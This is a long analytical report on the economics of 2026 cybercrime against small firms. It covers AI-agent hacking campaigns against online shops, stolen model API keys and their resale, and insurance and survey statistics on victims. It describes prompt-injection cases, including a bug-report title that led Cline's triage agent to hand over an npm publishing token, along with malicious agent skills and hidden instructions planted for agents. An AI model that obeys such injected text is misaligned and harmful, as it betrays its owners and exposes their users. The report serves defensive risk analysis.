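The October operator attacked selected shops rather than every shop on the internet, even though an attempt cost only $4. Snorre translates a typical task, which described its targets as genuine shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. Software that controls a web browser had already confirmed that each site accepted orders. The task gives no period for the traffic figures, but visits per month would be the usual measure.

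This is the kind of selection that Herley described, done automatically. Even a sign as common as "accepts orders" is useful, because it rules out sites where an attack would be pointless. Testing a checkout automatically probably costs a fraction of a cent, so it is worth doing before an attempt that costs only $4.

The lower limit on traffic makes sense for a skimmer, which earns in proportion to the number of people who pay. Suppose that 2% of visits end in a purchase. A shop with 200,000 visits a month takes 4,000 card payments, so a skimmer that runs for one month covers the $50 cost of a break-in if each card sells for a little over a cent. A shop with 5,000 visits takes only 100 payments, so each card has to sell for 50 cents. If the skimmer stays there for a year, though, about four cents per card is enough.

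The upper limit may have been meant to exclude the largest shops, which are more likely to employ people who would notice an intruder. Together, the limits leave mid-sized shops, like the middle group in the invented example. These were too small to be worth days of an expert's work but are worth a few dollars of model use.

Selection of targets continued after the automated part. In one prompt, the September operator told the agent to read a report on a target's weaknesses and say whether anything there was worth doing. The November operator first chose merchants in risky lines of business, then the companies that handled their card payments.

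This sorting was not very accurate. SharkNinja's support site held only product information, so it is unlikely to have passed a test for working checkouts. It may have come from a different list, or the agents may have reached it while looking for a way into something else. An agent told to get into a site can do so without knowing whether the site is valuable, and the company still has to remove the intruder.

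The lower limit is some reassurance for smaller sites. At the October campaign's pace of about 57 sites a day, one operator has good reason to attack the busiest suitable shops first, and the supply of people to sell stolen cards is limited. But the limit reflects what was worth attacking first in the autumn of 2026, and the operator could lower it by changing a number in a list. At that pace, one operator would get through about 20,000 sites in a year. Several operators using the same free programs would run out of busy shops sooner, and cheaper models would make it easier to justify moving on to quieter ones.

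Traffic also measures only one kind of value. A shop with few visitors may hold years of customer records, or its agent may have the keys to a payment account. The October operator's list would have missed that shop, but someone looking for mailboxes or keys would compile a different list.

A shop that rents its website from a large platform is safer than these figures suggest, because the platform fixes software flaws for all its customers. The attackers were looking for mistakes that differed from one company to another. The shop would still be exposed through its own passwords, the components it adds, and the payment companies that the November operator targeted.

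### What happens at a well-defended target

In February 2026, Amazon reported an earlier campaign in which AI helped a person rather than doing nearly all the work itself. A Russian-speaking attacker, or a small group, used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so anyone who takes it over has a way into that network. The attacker scanned the internet for firewalls with publicly accessible login pages and tried weak passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker chose victims by industry.

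This attacker generally gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones. Firms with a second login check, or with no login page open to the internet, were therefore much safer than other firms. Businesses have long been protected in this way. A business doesn't have to be impossible to break into as long as others are easier, because the attacker has limited time and a hard target takes up hours that could be spent on easy ones.

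Agents weaken that protection because they can keep trying for little money. In one of the October cases, described in Claims Journal, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They then searched public records for other systems connected with the company, found a control panel and spent hours on trial and error before they reported getting in. A human attacker with a thousand other sites to try would probably have moved on. If extra hours cost only a few dollars, an attacker can pay for them and run other attempts at the same time. The September operator ran 633 hours of Strix scans in 195 hours of elapsed time.

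Ordinary precautions still made a difference. About 11 of every 12 sites in the October campaign resisted attack, and the successful attacks in November started from common mistakes, such as default keys, simple database passwords and credentials left in public code. Persistence doesn't help an agent much if there are no such mistakes to find. But a firm can no longer assume an attacker will lose interest if the main website is secure, so it also has to consider forgotten servers and suppliers' login pages.

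The firewall campaign Amazon reported also differs from the later ones in how much the target's value mattered. The attacker looked for firewalls it could get through and found out afterwards who owned them, so low value offered no protection against the first break-in. The October operator put a little effort into choosing sites and then used a lot of machine time on each one. A small firm has to expect both kinds of attacker.

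### What the reports leave uncertain

Gambit, NorForge and SOCRadar all sell security, so alarming findings are good for their business. Sela's advice that organisations need "a security stack that matches the AI speed" is what one would expect from a seller. Amazon sells both cloud security and access to AI models. Still, the main facts about the break-ins don't depend entirely on the companies' word. Reuters examined the October panels itself, several victims confirmed that somebody had got in, and Gambit found skimmers on live websites. The November case has the least outside support. Faisal notes that SOCRadar relied entirely on files from the attacker's server and contacted no victim's systems to test them, though it did notify the organisations affected.

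Researchers also know about these operators only because the operators were careless. An operator who leaves 14 control panels open to the public may be careless in other ways, so a more competent criminal could have a higher success rate and lower costs. Snorre saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored attackers and supposes that they know how to secure a dashboard properly. These reports give no basis for estimating the number of careful operators. The known campaigns therefore set only a lower bound on the amount of this activity, and their success rates may not be typical.

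Nobody has published what any of the operators earned, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The thief had arranged the November cards in the format that sellers of stolen cards use, but SOCRadar had not seen them for sale and didn't test whether they still worked. The October operator seems to have been collecting access to sell or use later and may not have earned anything by the time Fagerland found the panels.

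After spending $7,000 over four weeks, the September operator roughly doubled the daily number of requests to the models. This is indirect evidence that the operator expected the campaign to make money. But people sometimes expand a business before the first sales come in, and criminals can misjudge a market. Even a profitable campaign wouldn't show that the smaller victims had paid for themselves, since the income from two companies could have covered the cost of attacking all the others.

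Banks can also reduce what thieves earn after a theft by replacing the stolen cards, because a replaced card is worth nothing to a buyer. SOCRadar offered card issuers the details they would need to do this. The faster issuers respond, the less time thieves have to make money from each card. That would make attacks on quiet shops unprofitable first, because a skimmer there may need months to collect enough cards to sell.

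## What attackers have taken from ordinary users' agents

The operators of those campaigns wanted payment cards and did not care whether a shop ran an AI agent. Other thieves in 2026 targeted agents or the accounts that pay for their models. Their victims ranged from a three-person startup to METR, a well-known non-profit that tests AI models, and the thieves rarely had to trick a model to get in.

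### Malicious skills and a poisoned update

OpenClaw users can add skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. In late January 2026, attackers uploaded skills disguised as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. OffSeq's *341 Malicious Clawed Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* describes how a researcher at the security company Koi found 341 of them with the help of an AI bot. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* that 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. They spread a program that steals passwords from Macs, along with keyloggers and backdoors, according to SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills*.

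By 5 February researchers had traced 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had posted 677. Bitdefender, another security company, judged about 17% of the skills it analysed in those first weeks to be malicious. ESET's scan in the spring found that only about one in 300 skills was malicious, but it covered several repositories, so the difference doesn't measure how ClawHub itself changed.

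A malicious skill can steal a password file, and it can also act through any account the agent is logged in to. Unit 42 explains that this is possible because a skill has all of the agent's authority. If the owner has connected a mailbox, the skill's author can read it without learning the password. VPN Central reports that many of the malicious skills had thousands of downloads and stayed available after takedowns, but download counts don't show how many people ran the skills or what they lost.

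Two weeks later, an attacker reached users of Cline, an AI coding agent, through its regular updates. Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. The attacker wrote an instruction into the title of one report, the agent followed it, and the attacker ended up with the maintainers' token for publishing new versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory on the incident, says the attacker's version contained one extra command, which installed OpenClaw on the user's machine.

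According to a timeline from StepSecurity, whose monitoring software flagged the release after 14 minutes, the bad version appeared at 11:26 UTC on 17 February and stayed up for almost eight hours, during which the registry recorded about 4,000 downloads. Automatic build systems probably made some of those downloads, so the number of people affected was smaller. The maintainers then cancelled the token, removed the AI agent that sorted the reports and switched to a publishing method that doesn't rely on a long-lived token, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

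In the Cline case, unlike the experiments described earlier, a prompt injection worked on an agent in everyday use and led to a real attack on other people. However, the injected agent belonged to the maintainers, and the attack didn't require injecting the users' own agents. The damage was probably small because the attacker installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but they could just as easily have installed a password stealer.

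Attackers had been using package registries to look for AI tools and keys since at least August 2025, when they published poisoned versions of Nx, a tool for building software. These versions looked for AI coding agents on the developer's machine and told them to search the machine for passwords and keys. In later npm attacks such as Shai-Hulud and Miasma, the malicious code copied itself into whatever the developer released next and collected keys from each machine it reached. Unit 42 thinks the keys stolen in those two attacks could supply the resale trade for years.

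### Bills for somebody else's AI

An agent usually reaches its model through an API key, a long password that a program sends with every request. The provider charges the key's owner, no matter who uses the key. Security companies call the theft of this access LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), published by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company Mandiant, reports that these thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud charges.

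One of the victims was a three-developer startup in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Over two days in February, someone with its API key ran up $82,314 in charges, mostly for Gemini models, Techzine reported. The developers asked for relief but said Google had not offered to reduce the bill (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). In April a software architect received a $25,000 bill, according to Kirk (2026) of the login company Okta in *Inside the underground market for AI access*.

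Attackers used far more credit on METR's account, but perhaps no faster. They took about $600,000 worth (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026). They had stolen the key in March, and nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, 2026). METR wasn't paying for the credits. If the attackers used the key for three weeks, they took about $29,000 a day, compared with $41,000 a day from the startup in Mexico. How much a thief can take depends on how much the account allows and how soon somebody notices, so a famous owner's key isn't necessarily worth more than an obscure one's. METR's prominence may have mattered in a later campaign, when attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data.

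In October attackers took API keys from many small users of OpenCode, a free coding agent, in a single breach. They broke into OpenCode Console, an online service where some users store their keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. The attackers got in overnight through an older system, and OpenCode announced the breach on 17 October. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that users complained of charges of hundreds of dollars, some above $1,000. The attackers kept trying to break into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours.

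OpenCode linked the theft to distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. A thief who wants those answers benefits directly from using the model and doesn't have to sell anything. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) notes that sceptics saw an ordinary break-in, and nobody had proved what the attackers did with the models.

Owners can lose money this way even if they have never run an agent. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), which summarises Google's findings, reports that thieves switched on cloud AI services for several victims who had never done so themselves. In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a company blamed its bill on a key it had created for Google Maps in 2018. Another developer in the thread objected that such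 an old key should never have gained access to Gemini without the owner's consent. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, a shop that once put a map on its website could have the same problem.

The bicycle shop avoids most of this if it rents its agent, because the provider holds the key and pays for the model. Anyone who talks to the agent can still get a little free computing from it, perhaps a few cents' worth at a time. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), some people persuade companies' customer-support chatbots to do unrelated jobs such as writing code.

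### The resale trade in 2026

A thief who steals model access needs customers, who are much easier to find than the money mules needed to exploit a stolen bank login. Frontier models are expensive, and some providers don't sell them in certain countries, including China. Unit 42 describes online shops called transfer stations that meet this demand by reselling access, many of them on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy the shop's own credits. Free software such as new-api then passes each request to the real provider using one of the shop's keys, replaces keys that stop working and tracks each customer's spending.

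Very little of this work needs a person. Kirk reports that sellers on underground forums offer "checkers" that automatically test whether a stolen login still works. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers were using exposed credentials in a transfer station within minutes. Google investigated one theft in which the attackers made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or about 17 a second. At that speed, the seller has no time or reason to find out who owns the key.

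Published prices vary widely. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reported that at the start of 2026 the marketplace silver.inc sold access to more than 30 AI providers for 40% to 60% less than the official price. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, says silver.inc sold through the chat services Telegram and Discord. By September, Kirk was finding discounts of 70% to 90%. Rescana, a security vendor, puts the price of a whole stolen account as low as $30.

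These discounts give a rough estimate of what each theft could have earned if the thief had resold all of the access.

| Victim | Charges | Resale at 40–60% off | Resale at 70–90% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenCode user | about $500 | $200–300 | $50–150 |
| Company with the old Maps key | $19,000 | $7,600–11,400 | $1,900–5,700 |
| Software architect | $25,000 | $10,000–15,000 | $2,500–7,500 |
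| Startup in Mexico | $82,314 | $33,000–49,000 | $8,200–25,000 |
| METR | $600,000 in credits | $240,000–360,000 | $60,000–180,000 |

Attackers probably earned less than their victims lost. In one of Google's cases, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a single victim incurred nearly $1 million in costs. A customer who used $2,000 worth of models in a month would have paid the reseller three cents per dollar of use. The reported cases also skew towards large thefts, because a theft of $40 rarely makes the news. The losses at OpenCode are probably more typical, since they cover a whole group of users rather than only those with the largest bills.

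Even so, a thief could have made thousands of dollars from the startup's key. In the invented example of 10,000 deployments, this three-person firm would belong in or above the middle group, whose members were worth $1,000 each. Its usual spending of $180 a month did not reflect that value.

Thieves compete with fraudsters who sell access without stealing it from anyone's account. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude, which collects the $100 credits Amazon gives new cloud customers and resells the access. It had nearly 900 active users. Other sellers use bots to open accounts in bulk. One AI video company received more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 addresses. Sold at 80% off, a $100 credit and a stolen key with a $100 limit each bring in $20. If fraudsters can keep collecting free credits, a key with such a limit is hardly worth stealing on its own. Falling prices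 caused the same problem for Carl, Herley's mass attacker.

A spending limit therefore caps what a thief can gain from a model key, just as the $40 refund limit caps what a thief can gain from the bicycle shop. With a limit of $50 a month, the thief gets $5 to $15 at September's discounts. But the limit helps only if the thief can't change it. Unit 42 reports that attackers who control a developer's whole account may remove its billing limits, turn off its alerts and create new keys. One attacker in Google's report kept creating and deleting accounts while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft.

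### What it pays to steal one key

Breaking into one firm to get its model access is a poor way to make money at $30 an account. The October campaign against online shops had to earn about $50 per successful break-in just to cover the cost of the models. Attackers who steal keys in bulk have much lower costs.

Okta analysed a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included dozens of working API keys and thousands of session tokens. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and the second login check. If "dozens" means about 60 keys, roughly one computer in 100 had one. At $30 each, the keys would have added about 30 cents to the average value of an infected computer. That is two or three times what buyers once paid for the whole machine, according to Herley's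 figures, but still far too little to cover the cost of an attacker's individual attention to each computer.

Some criminals trick people into handing over their session tokens. One group that Google tracks set up a page that posed as an application to join a community of AI users. The page sent applicants to the real service and asked them to copy back a block of data that contained the token. This method works just as well on hobbyists as on engineers at a bank.

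Stolen access also makes other attacks cheaper. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums. With stolen access at 80% off, an attempt that costs $4 in model fees would cost 80 cents. If one attempt in 12 succeeds, the break-even value falls from about $50 to about $10, excluding any cost of cashing in, and even the $40 deployments would be worth attacking. The saving may be smaller, because the October operator already used cheap models and stolen access can stop working mid-job.

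Small firms that buy discounted access also risk having their requests sent to a worse model than the one they paid for, and Unit 42 warns that the transfer station may record those requests. If the bicycle shop's agent used such a service to answer customers, the seller could read every email that the agent passed to the model.

### Passwords, mailboxes and permission to pay

Model access is the easiest thing to price, but an ordinary agent offers other things as well.

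| What the thief gets | What determines its value | What it takes to make money from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The spending limit and how soon the owner notices | Almost no work, because resale is automatic |
| Saved passwords and keys | What they open | Little work to sell in bulk, much more to empty a bank account |
| A trusted mailbox | How many people trust its messages | Software can write the messages, but the thief needs somewhere to receive the money |
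| Authority to make payments or refunds | The agent's limits | Cards, accounts or delivery addresses |
| A route to customers or suppliers | How many people depend on the owner | Anything from one automatic update to weeks of conversation |

Only model access is worth roughly the same whoever owns it, while the value of a password depends much more on the owner. A stolen login to an empty test account is worthless, but a login to a cloud system may lead to many more. Google found that thieves who broke into a company's cloud account often searched its code, logs and databases for further keys. They can automate that search, so it could also be worthwhile at a small company, which usually has fewer systems to reach.

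The value of the bicycle shop's mailbox to a thief depends on the shop's customers. Suppose the thief uses it to send a fake payment request to 2,000 of them. If 10% click, as in the German university trial, and 2.35% of those clicks lead to a $136 fraud, as in Heiding and colleagues' middle case, the thief gets about $640. More people might click because the message really comes from the shop, but one suspicious customer could end the fraud within an hour by phoning the shop. The thief also needs an account to receive the payments. The shop's mailbox still has considerable value, though a thief might earn somewhat more from a famous brand with the same number of customers.

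Thieves may also use personal details to reach customers in other ways. Okta's collection included thousands of digital access credentials called JSON Web Tokens, and nearly 18% of them contained readable names, phone numbers or email addresses. A thief can feed those details into a phishing program like the ones in the earlier experiments and needs no human help until somebody answers.

There is much less evidence that criminals have used an agent's authority to make payments. The $3 toll on fake documentation sites was a real attempt, but nobody knows whether any agent paid it. None of the thefts described in this section involved a refund agent. That may be because few small shops had such agents at the start of 2026, or because refunds are harder to turn into money than model keys, which can be resold within minutes.

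Researchers have taken attacks on agents further than criminals are known to have. Constantin reported that four teams demonstrated such attacks within about ten days in July 2026. One was the attack on Claude for Chrome described earlier. The malicious extension needed six lines of code to fake the user's click, and if the user had switched on the "Act without asking" setting, the assistant would read the user's Gmail without showing a request. These demonstrations show that attackers can reach a mailbox, but not that anyone has made money from one. In the thefts with known losses, the attackers used stolen keys, so a more obedient or more suspicious model would have made no difference.

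### Victims nobody chose

In most of these cases, the attackers reached users through a shared supplier, without deciding whether each user was worth attacking. They published skills on one marketplace, took over one publisher's updates, poisoned packages in one registry or broke into one company that stored keys. Everyone who relied on that supplier was then exposed. Herley's targeted attacker, by contrast, has to find the few people worth the effort.

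Suppose the Cline attack took $2,000 worth of the attacker's time, or 50 cents for each of 4,000 downloads. If the poisoned version had contained a password stealer, and one download in ten had yielded an AI account that sold for $30, the attacker would have earned $12,000. Nobody could have earned that by studying 4,000 developers one at a time. Even at the $1.35 it cost Carlini and colleagues to examine a browser extension, the examination alone would have cost $5,400, and the attacker would still have had to trick most of the developers.

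The attackers do choose the supplier, and they may choose a small one. A firm with two employees and hardly any revenue can publish a plugin that thousands of people install. An attacker might target that firm for its ability to send all of them an update, even if it has little money to steal. For a small deployer that also publishes software, skills or templates, the number of people who install what it makes is therefore a better measure of target value than its revenue.

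Thieves can also find individual keys in bulk. Google's investigators traced some thefts to keys that developers had left in public code on GitHub. A program that searches GitHub for keys finds those belonging to students, startups and large companies alike. The owner's size matters only if the account's limits reflect it, and the limits on the Mexican startup's account evidently did not.

When attackers breach a supplier that many users share, the victims can at least get help together. OpenCode emailed the affected users the morning after the break-in. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the attackers had seen, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to refund its customers for the stolen credits. The startup in Mexico had to argue about its bill alone. Unit 42 warns that victims generally have little chance of recovering such charges and that the cost could bankrupt a small business,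 even though the thief may have earned only a fraction of it.

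## Victim statistics and studies of criminals

Investigators tend to publish the cases that stand out, so individual cases can't show how often small firms are harmed. Insurers, police and government statisticians count victims more systematically. Their latest figures show how much risk a small firm faced up to the end of 2025, before criminals used AI agents to break into online shops in bulk.

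### Most victims are small

The American telecoms company Verizon gathers incident records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,625 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The victim's size was known in only 7,619 cases, and in 7,153 of those (94%) the victim had no more than 1,000 employees. Among ransomware victims of known size, the share was about 96%.

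Verizon's breach data come from cases that contributors happened to see, not from a random sample. Verizon attributes nearly all the small firms' breaches to outsiders who wanted money, although insiders caused 12% of breaches overall. Small firms also have careless and dishonest staff, so contributors probably recorded the victim's size mainly in ransomware and similar cases. Verizon warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples of it are available.

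However, being small didn't protect the firms on the list. Verizon says ransomware groups often attack as many organisations as they can, hoping some will pay. Stolen passwords were in circulation for 38% of the victims, and 29% had unpatched devices at the edge of their networks. Their revenue mattered much less. Across all sizes, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If one in three small firms paid, and paid only a tenth of that amount, the attacker would earn an average of about $4,700 per victim. Many small firms were therefore worth attacking even before AI agents could carry out the attacks.

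NetDiligence (2025), which collects claims data from cyber insurers, found that large companies made up just 2% of its dataset but more than half of all incident costs.

A list of victims made up mostly of small firms doesn't show that a small firm runs a high risk, because most firms are small. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake a share of breaches for a probability. Calculating a probability also requires counting the firms that weren't breached.

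### The risk to one firm

The British government surveys a random sample of firms, whether or not anyone has attacked them. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, interviewers asked 2,112 businesses about the previous 12 months. Overall, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, including unsuccessful phishing emails. The rate was 42% for firms with fewer than ten employees and 69% for those with 250 or more. Under a narrower legal definition, 19% of businesses had been victims of a cyber crime.

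The table below applies the cyber crime rates to 1,000 businesses. The number of firms of each size is an assumption, but it reproduces both overall rates.

| Employees | Businesses | Chance of a cyber crime in a year | Victims | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 820 | 17% | 139 | 74% |
| 10–49 | 150 | 24% | 36 | 19% |
| 50–249 | 25 | 41% | 10 | 5% |
| 250 or more | 5 | 48% | 2 | 1% |

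Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 93% of the victims, but a firm in the smallest size group is only a little more than a third as likely to be a victim as one in the largest. Both facts are compatible with attackers ignoring size, since a company with 500 employees has far more people to send phishing emails to than one with five. Small firms have the higher rate of victimization per employee.

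The difference in risk may also be smaller than it looks. DSIT and the Home Office point out that small organisations may have less sophisticated monitoring and so may miss more attacks. Missed attacks could also lower the figure for retail and wholesale businesses like the bicycle shop, which had the lowest rate of any sector, at 31%, but were less likely than other businesses to treat security as a priority. The survey excludes sole traders, so it covers few of the people who run an agent entirely on their own.

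Phishing accounted for most of the crimes. Only 3% of businesses had suffered any other type of cyber crime, such as hacking or ransomware. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack of the year at £0, and three-quarters put it at £200 or less. But the most expensive 5% of these cases at micro and small firms cost at least £4,000. Since 42% to 46% of those firms noticed a breach or attack, about one in 50 had a case that expensive. The survey is too small to measure the rare cases that cost much more.

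### What insurers pay for

Insurance claims are a better measure of serious losses, because a firm doesn't claim for a phishing email that everyone ignored. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives the number of claims per 100 policies in 2025.

| Region | Small firms | Middle-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.39 | 5.22 | 9.95 |
| Europe and the UK | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
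| Australia and New Zealand | 0.29 | 1.34 | 14.22 |

(Small means revenue below $100 million in the United States and up to $10 million elsewhere.)

In the United States, large firms claimed about seven times as often as small ones. Among Coalition's more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, those with more than $100 million in revenue claimed five times as often as smaller ones (Coalition, 2026). Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives Coalition's overall rate as 1.54%, so the rate for its smaller customers must have been somewhat lower. By either insurer's figures, roughly one in 70 small American policyholders made a claim that year.

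Lawsuits explain part of the American gap between large and small firms. Chubb attributes much of the difference between American and European claim rates for larger firms to third-party lawsuits, which are rare in Europe. The European rates may therefore be closer to the risk of attack, and in Europe the advantage of being small had almost disappeared. However, a large company usually has to bear more of each loss before its insurance pays, so it has less reason to claim for a minor attack, and its claims understate its true risk.

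Insured firms also differ from uninsured ones. In the British survey, 47% of businesses had some insurance against cyber attacks. Many of the rest may never have thought about the subject, and their defences may well be worse.

The average American claim in 2025 was about $142,000 for a small firm and $4.4 million for a large one, but the smaller loss can do more damage. It is almost 3% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $5 million, while $4.4 million is less than 0.5% for any company in Chubb's large group. A firm with $5 million in revenue would probably claim less than the average, because the small group includes much bigger businesses.

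Small firms may also be less able to stop an attack once it has begun. According to Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped a ransomware attack before the attackers could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos sells security products, and even the firms in its smallest group are ten times the size of the bicycle shop.

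### Whether the risk has changed

The European figures in Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) are the clearest sign that attackers may have turned to smaller firms. Small firms made 1.58 claims per 100 policies in 2025, up from 0.85 the year before, and their average claim rose from about $51,000 to $83,000. Mid-size and large businesses claimed less often in 2025 than in any of the previous five years.

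Cheaper attacks could have caused this rise, but the small-firm rate had also been 1.58 in 2020, so it may have just returned to its old level. Small firms' claim rate rose much less in the United States, from 1.21 to 1.39, and hardly at all in Australia and New Zealand. Chubb's tables don't give the number of policies, and a change in which small firms bought its insurance could also have raised the rate.

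In the British survey, by contrast, the share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% between the 2023/2024 and 2024/2025 surveys and was still 43% in the latest one. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributes the fall mainly to micro and small firms noticing less phishing. Ransomware attacks affected 3% of businesses in each of the first two surveys and 1% in the latest, while in Verizon's data ransomware grew from 44% to 48% of breaches. The two trends are compatible, because ransomware can make up a larger share of the breaches that investigators see even while fewer firms suffer it.

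These figures are too old to show what AI-run attacks have done to small firms. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and the data from the insurers and the British survey end that December. The known campaigns against online shops began in July 2026. If Verizon keeps the same calendar, its next edition should cover the September and October campaigns but not the November one.

Even new data may be too coarse to detect a small rise in attacks. The British sample includes 1,154 micro businesses, so their measured breach rate could change by about four percentage points from one year to the next by chance. That is nearly 50,000 firms, if there are as many micro businesses as the table above assumes. The measure of crimes other than phishing is more sensitive, but it could still miss a rise that affected fewer than about 14,000 businesses. The three campaigns of autumn 2026 are known to have compromised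 about 135 organisations in total, across several countries.

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that 22,364 of the complaints, or 2.2%, related to AI, and that those victims lost almost $893 million. The AI-related complaints mostly described scams that used AI to imitate people or write messages.

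Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-related email fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is about 1% of the $3 billion that ASIS International reports for all business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business mailbox. The true share is probably higher, because the $30 million includes only cases where the victim noticed the AI and reported it, and good AI-written text is hard to recognize.

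The FBI also hears about only part of the harm, and its totals don't separate small businesses from large ones. It recorded just over $32 million in ransomware losses for the year, which equals about 120 times Coalition's average ransomware claim of $269,000.

None of these sources counts attacks on AI agents separately, so they can't show whether such attacks are rare. The British survey's list of attack types includes phishing, malware and account takeovers, but has no entry for an agent that followed an attacker's instructions. If somebody used a hidden instruction to make the bicycle shop's agent send out its customer list, the owner might report it as unauthorised access or "other", or might never notice. Chubb mentions incidents in which employees put personal data into a public chatbot, but doesn't say how many there were.

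### What criminals were doing with AI

Anthropic's records show how criminals use its model, Claude, before they reach a victim. For its 2026 report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had penalised for using Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Some asked for code, and others used Claude as an agent to carry out part of an attack.

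The researchers compared this activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median user had asked for help with about 15 techniques, and a few had asked about 40 or 50. They also checked how many known malicious programs already used each technique. For AI-assisted work on malware and tools, the median was 55 programs. Less than 2.5% of that work involved techniques found in one known program or none.

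Attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things. This should give small firms little reassurance, because familiar techniques already work on firms that haven't fixed well-known weaknesses, and AI can increase the threat just by making those techniques cheaper. But Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793, or at most seven, as high or critical risks. The study also covers only users whom Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show what criminals did with downloadable models or other companies' services.

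AI use had not obviously changed how attackers got into networks. Phishing made up 44% of the entry methods these users sought AI help with, yet its share of the breaches in Verizon's data had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may bring unskilled attackers' writing up to an ordinary standard without making their emails more successful than everyone else's. AI may also help them defraud individuals, whom Verizon's data leave out.

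Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the ways in, and breaches of this kind did increase. Flaws became the most common way into victims' networks, at 31% of breaches. AI may have contributed, but so did slow repairs. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and fixing them fully took 43 days instead of 32.

The academic criminologists Hughes, Collier and Thomas found even less enthusiasm for agents. Up to January 2026, they saw almost no talk on underground forums of using agents to automate the logistics of crime. By contrast, three US Secret Service employees write in an appendix to Verizon's report that agents can now automate every stage of cybercrime, including laundering the proceeds. The appendix describes what is possible and gives no count of cases, so Hughes and colleagues offer better evidence about what ordinary offenders were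 doing at the time.

Criminals' interest in AI agents had grown by October 2026, when Claims Journal described the agents as increasingly common in the criminal underground and cited a new Bitsight report on criminals' discussions of how to use autonomous tools. Forum discussion can greatly exceed actual use, and people who sell tools there have reason to exaggerate. But Bitsight's search would also miss the careful criminals whom Hughes and colleagues thought they might be missing.

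The number of criminals who use agents may matter less than it did for earlier tools. At the pace of the October campaign against online shops, ten operators would break into about 17,000 sites in a year, three-quarters as many as the breaches in Verizon's report. Many of those break-ins would yield nothing. Still, a survey could correctly find that hardly any criminals used agents while those few were attacking many small firms.

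There is less evidence about criminals who want to attack other people's agents. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for hiding instructions in content that agents read. This fits with an earlier finding by Forcepoint, which in April found the same hidden wording on several websites. With a ready-made tool, buyers wouldn't have to write their own injections, so criminals with little skill could try it on small deployers. But developing such a tool doesn't mean that anyone has made money from it.

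### How small firms act on their beliefs

In the Australian survey described earlier, one owner in three thought their business was too small to be a target. The British survey instead measured how high a priority security was for senior management. It was a low priority at 30% of micro businesses, where the person answering is usually the boss, compared with 8% of medium-sized businesses and none of the large ones.

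An owner who gives security a low priority may still expect phishing every week, but expect it to cost nothing, as it did for the median business in 2025. On those figures, a firm with little to lose could reasonably spend little on security, but the first sign that attackers' costs have fallen may be a large loss.

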